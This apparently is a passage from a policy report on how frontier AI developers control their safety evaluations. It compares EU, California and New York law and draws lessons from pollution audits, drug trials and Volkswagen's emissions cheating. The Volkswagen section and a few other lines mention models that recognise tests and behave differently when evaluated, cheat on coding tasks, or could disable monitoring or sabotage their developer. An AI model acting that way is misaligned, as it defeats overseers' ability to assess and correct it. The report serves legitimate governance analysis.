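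DeepSeek could not choose which three models CAISI tested, limit the testing time or edit the report, because it had published the models' weights. Other researchers can download the same models and rerun the public benchmarks. This check is useful because the Trump administration wanted to promote American AI over Chinese rivals and so had an interest in the result. Researchers cannot rerun the private benchmarks, so they have to trust CAISI's results on those.

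The 94% figure probably matters more to ordinary businesses than to determined attackers, who could train the safeguards out of any open-weight model. CAISI could test the models freely only once DeepSeek had released the weights. By then anyone could get a copy, so CAISI could warn people about the models but could not keep attackers from getting them.

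## Legal limits on the four powers in the European Union, California and New York

A developer can withdraw from a voluntary testing agreement but cannot opt out of a law that applies to it. Three laws deal directly with how frontier developers assess their models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Only the European law lets a public authority test a model without the developer's consent. The two American laws leave nearly every decision about testing to the developer but require it to publish an account of those decisions.

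| Power | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Limited: four risks are compulsory, and the AI Office can run its own tests | Mostly disclosure | Mostly disclosure |
| Design | Limited: minimum quality, and outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Disclosure only | Disclosure only |
| Evidence | Removed as regards the AI Office, largely kept as regards the public | Limited: the developer must publish summaries but may redact them | Limited in the same way |
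| Scoring | Kept at first, but the European Commission can overrule the developer | Kept, with disclosure | Kept, with disclosure |

### The four compulsory risks in Europe

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks.

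Article 55 is short, and the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. The Code is less binding than the Act, but a signatory that ignores it loses its easiest way to prove compliance.

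Signatories must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. They lose part of their power over scope because they cannot drop any of the four risks the Code specifies. The Code probably explains why OpenAI's governance document covers harmful manipulation, even though the company leans towards monitoring that risk after release. A developer that must assess a risk can still have a lot of say in how seriously it tests for it.

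The Code also requires signatories to finish a full assessment before they put a model on the European market, and to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's six-monthly reviews follow the update rule, including its exception for a company about to release a more capable model.

Internal deployment is the largest gap. The Act's duties apply when a company places a model on the European market, so a model used only for the company's own research may not be covered. Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company did not plan to release, could fall into this gap.

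### When Europe requires outside evaluators

The Code sets a minimum quality for tests, though developers still choose the tasks. They must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must give their testing teams enough time, computing power and access.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies. This reverses the default in OpenAI's framework, in which the company promises outside evaluation only if it thinks a deployment needs it.

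The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, usually an earlier model that has already gone through a full assessment. This avoids repeating expensive tests after a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, partly with quick benchmarks. If those benchmarks miss a new ability, outside evaluators will not have a chance to find it.

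The second exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is reasonable for a field with few evaluators, but the developer does not have to delay the release until an evaluator becomes available.

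After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. This access is far better than the public's and lets evaluators look for dangers that the pre-release tests missed. But as with Anthropic's redacted reports, the developer decides which evaluators to admit. It must publish its criteria for choosing them, but the AI Office does not approve the choice.

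How much access counts as adequate before release is less settled, as the disagreement between Charnock and colleagues and Apollo Research showed.

### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A signatory must send the office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of adopting it. By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must also supply a Model Report, which it can redact only where national security law requires.

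The developer has to explain in the Model Report how it identified and tested each risk, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests. The developer attaches any reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no outside evaluators, it has to explain which exception applied.

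These rules remove most of the developer's evidence power with respect to the AI Office. The Commission can also demand documents under Article 91 of the Act if it needs them to check compliance. It could probably use that article to obtain much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment and refused to give a committee of the British Parliament, if the material concerns a model the Act covers.

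The public gets far less information than European officials do. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. Officials may therefore know about a weak test that customers and independent scientists are unaware of.

### The Commission's power to test and to overrule

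Under the Code, each developer sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it still reaches the first verdict. It doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model, but the Commission can later reach a different verdict and act on it.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk across the Union. The Office can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or other technical means. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its own tests and safeguards.

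If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses access, or breaks its other duties under these rules, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

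Scientists outside both the company and the Commission can formally prompt such an investigation. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Act's scientific panel was set up on 1 June with 60 experts, at least 80% of them from the EU and closely associated countries. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" when a model presents a concrete risk at European level. The Commission can then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to, and it can also investigate without an alert.

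All of this is now in force for new models. The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to investigate and fine them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the Commission used any of these powers against a frontier developer in their first four months. A lack of public cases would not show that it hadn't, because it can request documents or open a dialogue without announcing it.

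Developers have ceded part of their evidence power to the AI Office, along with the final say on whether a model stays on the European market. The timing of the Office's tests is a weakness. The Act has no general system of approval before release, so the Office will usually start from a Model Report that arrives at about the same time as the model. Testing after release may be good enough for a jailbreak that a patch can fix, but it would be much less useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

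### SB 53 in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, reviews its assessments before deployment or extensive internal use, and uses third parties to assess risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime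 without meaningful human oversight.

**Scope.** The definition establishes which risks developers must address, but not which tests they must run. SB 53 goes further than the AI Act on internal deployment. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months by default, although a developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

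**Design.** The law sets no minimum for elicitation, access or testing time. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, its transparency report must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but it may lawfully report that none were. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

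**Evidence.** The same report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and give their results. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

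That is better than a silent omission, but it applies only to redactions, and a developer can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without redacting anything. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would be hard to use against a statement such as Anthropic's claim that its research had sped up "not yet by a factor of 2", which was true on the company's own central estimate.

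**Scoring.** The developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold and whether to release it. Under SB 53, California cannot block a release, but it can penalise a developer that does not follow its own framework.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold for counting as large, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. In the European Union, the maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million.

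The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards, which OpenAI denied. It is unclear whether the attorney general has taken any action. Under SB 53, a court could now decide what OpenAI's promises meant, whereas before 2026 critics could only complain that the company had not kept them.

Fining developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A company can be fined for skipping a test it said it would run before every release, but a violation will be very hard to prove if it wrote only that it "may consider further testing where appropriate". A company can also amend a demanding promise, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

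### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but had already agreed with the legislature to change it. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

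The amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it very close to California's law. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Large developers must therefore summarise their risk assessments, give the results and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. The grounds for redaction are also the same, and developers must justify their redactions and keep records of them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company can put all this in the system card it already publishes.

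The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the courts some scoring power. The final law dropped that ban. It also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

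The maximum fine also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

New York may still be stricter than California in practice. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funds it through charges on large developers, and lets it write rules. With its own income and staff, the office could press companies for fuller accounts of their tests. It is unlikely to bring back the audits by regulation, since legislators deliberately left them out.

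### Carnegie's findings on putting SB 53 into practice

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making that approach work. The guide argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because regulating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use.

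They call the law a "critical first step" and say others should follow. Three early decisions will shape how well it works: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for evaluations, because the legal duty to follow the frameworks will barely constrain companies if California accepts vague ones.

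Singer and colleagues also say that California still needs to strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but the state would depend on the developer's own summaries to learn that such automation was under way.

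Under SB 53, California's officials receive summaries and incident reports, employees who report certain dangers are protected, and the attorney general can sue. But the law doesn't give any official the power to demand access to a model or order a new test. For now, most verification has to come from evaluators whom the developers invite. The guide is therefore more accurate when it describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management than when it describes the law as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim.

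Some people who worked on the guide have since joined organisations with a stake in which powers developers keep. Michael Chen went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, is now at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the guide before moving, and it recommends more scrutiny of developers.

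Other reviewers were harsher. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. To support its criticism, the group quoted the California report that inspired the law: "Transparency alone is insufficient". The report had cited the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding of their products despite the available evidence.

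This criticism is persuasive when applied to evaluations. A published result is most useful to outsiders when they can tell how the developer got it, and SB 53 lets the developer decide how much of that to explain. But disclosure makes some failures easier to spot. A company that reports honestly can't quietly stop inviting evaluators, because it has to state the extent of outside testing for every new frontier model. In the earlier example of the evaluator who tests nine models but not the tenth, the developer would have to disclose the gap in its report on the tenth.

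### Proposals for a federal law

Congress has considered several bills that would go further than state laws but has passed none. On 29 September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz blocked the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Its sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, had sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. The bill would create an AI Safety Board with enforceable technical standards and require developers to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Cruz thought this gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. The objection did not defeat the bill, and Warner promised to keep pushing it. Cruz was working with John Thune and Amy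 Klobuchar on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Warner's separate Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). Josh Hawley's older bill would make the Energy Department test advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The FRONTIER Act, which was before a House committee, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers,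 with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

These bills would divide the four powers differently. Warner's two bills and Hawley's would stop developers from choosing whether the government sees a model before release. The Senate draft could take away the final verdict as well. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer choose its verifier, but the verifier would judge whether the company reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level and would have a legal right to unredacted material.

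OpenAI published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the proposal's central idea as "reverse federalism": Congress would turn the state laws in California, New York and Illinois into a national law and then stop the states from adding their own rules. OpenAI also wants to strengthen the federal testing centre at NIST.

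A single set of national rules would spare developers from following slightly different laws in each state, and a stronger centre could supply the independent testing that SB 53 lacks. But if Congress overrode state laws before strengthening the centre, and left the centre's testing voluntary, developers would keep nearly all their current powers and no state could take them away.

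## Evidence from other industries on dividing these powers

Lawmakers have little direct evidence for choosing between these bills, because no public experiment compares AI developers that kept a power with developers that lost it. Other industries have faced similar problems for longer. Researchers ran a randomised experiment in India on who hires and pays pollution auditors. Studies of antidepressants and heart drugs have examined unpublished results and measures of success chosen late. Volkswagen cheated on an emissions test that it could predict in detail.

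### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, the same arrangement that AI Frontiers criticised in proposals for licensed AI verifiers. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

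Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. They randomly placed about half of the plants in a reformed system for two years and left the others under the old one. The reform had four parts:

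- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not replace its auditor.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

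Near the end of the second year, the researchers ran back-checks under the old system too. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They favoured figures just below the limit, presumably because these were less likely to attract the regulator's attention than figures far below it. The pattern was especially clear for particles in the air:

| | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Back-check readings at 75–100% of the limit |
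|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator usually saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme cases. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. More honest AI evaluations might likewise change little if nobody acts on them.

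The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts because every plant in the reformed system got all four. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

For AI, the most useful finding is that the same audit firms reported differently when somebody else hired, paid and checked them. This supports proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund. The size of the effect probably won't carry over, because many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented readings, whereas the concessions that METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report* were much milder. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the reform needed. If only three evaluators are qualified to test a frontier model, random assignment leaves a developer much less uncertain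 about which one it will get.

AI evaluators also need more time to learn how a developer works than an auditor needs to sample a chimney's emissions. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial auditing, and that length would make sense for AI evaluators too.

Back-checks would be harder to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same method should get similar figures, but AI evaluators don't yet agree on a method. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how it counted cheating. A second team could rerun a sample of tests with the same model version, tools and marking rules. That would catch mistakes and invented results, but not a poor test. Gujarat could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit, while most AI developers can still refuse an evaluator they don't want.

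### Antidepressant trials missing from the journals

A drug company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it plans to rely on, describe its methods in advance, and later hand over the results, including the raw data. For many years, however, companies had much more freedom over what they sent to medical journals, where doctors look for evidence, so the FDA could see results that the public could not.

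*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, which involved 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with what journals published about them.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive against the FDA's judgement | No article found |
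|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgement, the authors highlighted some other, favourable result, and nine of those articles left out the disappointing main result.

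Turner and colleagues found that the average benefit of antidepressants looked 32% larger in journals than in the FDA's data. Each drug still did better than a placebo when they combined its trials, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit. They could not tell whether companies had held back the negative trials or journals had rejected them.

Some of the missing trials had been published, but only in articles that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 23 had appeared only in such articles and nine had not appeared at all. Only 12% of the combined articles addressed the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. A company can therefore publish data from a trial without reporting the trial's most important result.

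Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with roughly a tenth for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit was about half as large. New rules introduced in the meantime, which required companies to register trials publicly and report their results, probably helped, but the comparison does not prove it.

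AI researchers could not easily repeat this work, because they have no equivalent of the FDA's files. The 2008 comparison depended on a regulator that held the full set of trials and on a public right to see its reviews. For eight of the drugs, its researchers used reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. Europe's AI Office now receives much fuller reports than the public does, but not a list of every test a developer ran. In the United States, Protect Democracy's request for documents about the government's AI testing framework produced almost nothing readable.

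A public register of planned evaluations would let readers notice when a result never appeared. It would have to define a test more carefully than a register of drug trials does, because a drug trial is a large project with a clear start, while a developer may run the same benchmark hundreds of times as it adjusts a model. The register could be limited to tests a developer intends to use in a release decision. If a result might help attackers, the developer could publish the overall finding without the details.

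AI results would also have to come out much faster than drug results. Prozac was the same drug in 2008 as when the FDA approved it in 1987, so a late correction could still help doctors. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Heart trials and choosing the outcome in advance

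A researcher can publish every trial and still mislead readers by measuring many outcomes and presenting the best one as the main result. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten unrelated outcomes. Registering a trial in advance guards against this because researchers must name their main outcome before they see the data.

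*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication of the results | 0 | 25 |
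| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to present one of those measures as the main outcome, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat experiment, because registration was not the only thing that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more directly involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could set aside some other explanations, such as tougher comparisons, which do not seem to explain the drop because researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods. Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration had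 caused the change.

Registration is attractive for AI because developers could keep their power to design and score tests and would only have to make certain choices before seeing the results. A developer could file a plan with a regulator or evaluator specifying the model version, the computing budget, the rule for handling cheating and the score that would cross a threshold. If OpenAI had filed its internal thresholds for gpt-oss, METR could have checked the verdict against them. A filed plan could also have settled whether xAI's limit on lying applied to its coding model.

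Heart researchers broadly agree that deaths and heart attacks matter, and they can count them. AI evaluators have no comparable measure of how close a model is to replacing a weapons expert. A developer could register an easy test, follow its plan exactly and learn very little. Models may also outgrow a registered test before anyone uses it, as Mythos 5 outgrew METR's hardest tasks.

Strict registration could be harmful if it made evaluators ignore unexpected results. A drug researcher who finds an unexpected benefit should usually confirm it in a new trial, but an evaluator who unexpectedly finds that a model can disable monitoring should report it immediately. A sensible rule for AI would therefore require developers to register the tests they use as evidence of safety, while still letting unplanned tests count as warnings.

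### Volkswagen and the predictable test

US regulators set both the emissions limit that Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet and the standard test they had to pass. But the test followed a published pattern of driving, which the car performed on rollers in a laboratory. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), Volkswagen's engineers realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the new limit on nitrogen oxides and would also sell well enough, so they wrote software that recognised the test.

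Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. The cars' emission controls worked well enough to pass the test, but the software turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2014 the engineers made the software better at detecting a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel.

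Outsiders exposed the difference between diesel cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team from West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team drove varied routes in California and took one car nearly 4,000 kilometres. Two of the cars were also tested in a California regulator's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

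The team published its results in March 2014, but Volkswagen misled regulators about the cause for about 18 more months. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company in September 2015. A week later, the agency announced that it would screen cars for such software, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Its civil settlement required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the fraud.

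An AI developer that lets outsiders write the tests and set the pass mark could still get a misleadingly good result if it knows the tasks in advance. It could train a model on them, or they could end up in its training data by accident. A model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, but an honest AI developer might not know that its model behaves differently during a test, so asking the developer would not be enough.

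The Volkswagen case also suggests that only part of a test needs to be secret. The emissions limit was public throughout, and the road tests worked because the cars' software could not match them to the standard test pattern. AI evaluators could similarly publish the threshold and the kinds of ability they measure, but keep the individual tasks private and change them often.

Evaluators could also copy the road test by comparing a model's behaviour in evaluations with records of its ordinary work. This should work fairly well for common misbehaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks, but less well for the rare, severe harms that most concern frontier evaluators. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, but a model may go months without a real opportunity to sabotage its developer, and nobody can safely let it help build a real weapon to see whether it succeeds. The university's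 team needed only cars that were already on the road, whereas outsiders who want to study a model's work inside a company need the developer to show them the records.

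## Which combinations of powers undermine credibility

Few developers keep all four powers in every setting, and none has given up all four. The table shows which powers a developer holds under each kind of arrangement as of December 2026. "Partly ceded" means the law removes part of that power.

| Arrangement | Scope | Design | Evidence | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
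| Private evaluation, by invitation | Kept or shared | Delegated, except for model access | Shared; developer can often redact | Kept; evaluator may publish its own findings |
| US government testing | Shared | Delegated, except for model access | Shared with the government, which has stopped publishing | Kept on release; government decides which models its framework covers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Shared | Delegated, except for model access | Shared; institute publishes some results | Kept; institute may publish its own findings |
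| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly ceded | Partly ceded | Ceded to the AI Office, largely kept from the public | First verdict kept; Commission can overrule it |
| California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act | Kept, with disclosure | Kept, with disclosure | Partly ceded: must publish summaries, may redact | Kept, with disclosure |

Several rows can apply to the same model. In every row, the developer still decides first whether its model is safe enough to release, and the public does not get a full list of the tests the developer ran.

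### A worked example

Credibility here means how far a favourable result should move an informed reader towards believing that a model is safe. That depends on how often a safe model would produce the result and how often a dangerous one would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, combines these chances with what the reader believed before:

odds of safety afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if safe ÷ chance if dangerous)

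Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model passes a test 90% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 safe models and 1,000 dangerous ones, 900 safe models and 200 dangerous ones would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 900 in 1,100 chance of being safe, or about 82%.

Suppose the developer runs five such tests, whose errors are independent, and reveals only that the model passed at least one. A safe model almost always passes at least one. A dangerous model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so it passes at least one with probability 0.67. The reader should therefore put the probability that the model is safe at only 0.60.

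The developer could instead run a single test and loosen the pass mark, so that a dangerous model passes half the time. A reader who sees a pass should then put the probability that the model is safe at 0.64. If the developer loosens the pass mark and also runs several tests, a dangerous model gets at least one pass 97% of the time, and the reader is almost back at even odds.

| What the developer does | Chance of this result if safe | Chance if dangerous | Probability of safety |
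|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one test and publishes the pass | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Loosens the pass mark on one test | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Runs five tests, reveals only that at least one was a pass | Almost 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Does both | Almost 1 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

Developers use scoring power when they move the pass mark and evidence power when they hide results. Either one alone does a lot of damage, but readers still learn something from the evaluation. If a developer does both, readers learn almost nothing, even though the developer has not lied.

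The probabilities in the last column depend on the reader's initial belief, but the ratio between the two chances does not. A safe model is 4.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce an ordinary published pass. When the developer does both, the ratio falls to 1.03, which should barely change anyone's belief. These figures assume that the reader knows what the developer did. A reader who takes every announcement for an ordinary pass will put the probability that the model is safe at 0.82 in all four cases.

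Publishing all five results removes the problem of hidden failures, and the reader ends up knowing far more than one test could show:

| Tests passed out of five | Probability of safety, original pass mark | Probability of safety, looser pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Four | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Three | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Two or fewer | 0.04 or less | 0.03 or less |

Full publication even makes up for much of the damage from a loose pass mark, if readers know how loose it is. But the benefit depends on the tests having independent errors. If all five tests share one fault, such as a test harness too weak to reveal the model's abilities, five passes may be little better evidence than one.

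Publication does not make a test informative if the test doesn't measure the relevant risk. Suppose the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Safe and dangerous models are about equally likely to pass a test of unrelated skills, so a pass barely changes the odds that the model is safe.

### When silence is bad news

Readers can sometimes protect themselves by distrusting any developer that says too little. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains when this works, using the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. An unlabelled box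 presumably has none. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and might as well disclose everything.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any piece of data about a product but cannot misreport it. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he withholds, so his best strategy is to report everything. This result holds only if buyers can tell that something is missing, which in effect means they can check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

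In the worked example, everybody would then know that the developer had run one test. If it published only passes, publishing nothing would lower the probability of safety from 0.50 to 0.11, exactly as publishing a failure would, so the developer would have no reason to hide a failure.

The argument fails when readers don't know what evidence exists. Dye (1985) used this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* to help explain why company managers can withhold bad news. In Dye's model, a manager may or may not have evidence, so one with bad evidence can stay silent and look like one with none. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that the AI developer ran the test. Silence now lowers their estimate of the probability of safety to 0.38, so a developer with a failed test is much better off saying nothing than admitting it.

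Large sets of results offer more ways to disclose selectively. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) shows that a sender with a lot of discouraging data can drop observations until the rest look like the complete data of a sender with a better product and fewer observations. Readers know senders may do this, so they also discount data from senders who have hidden nothing.

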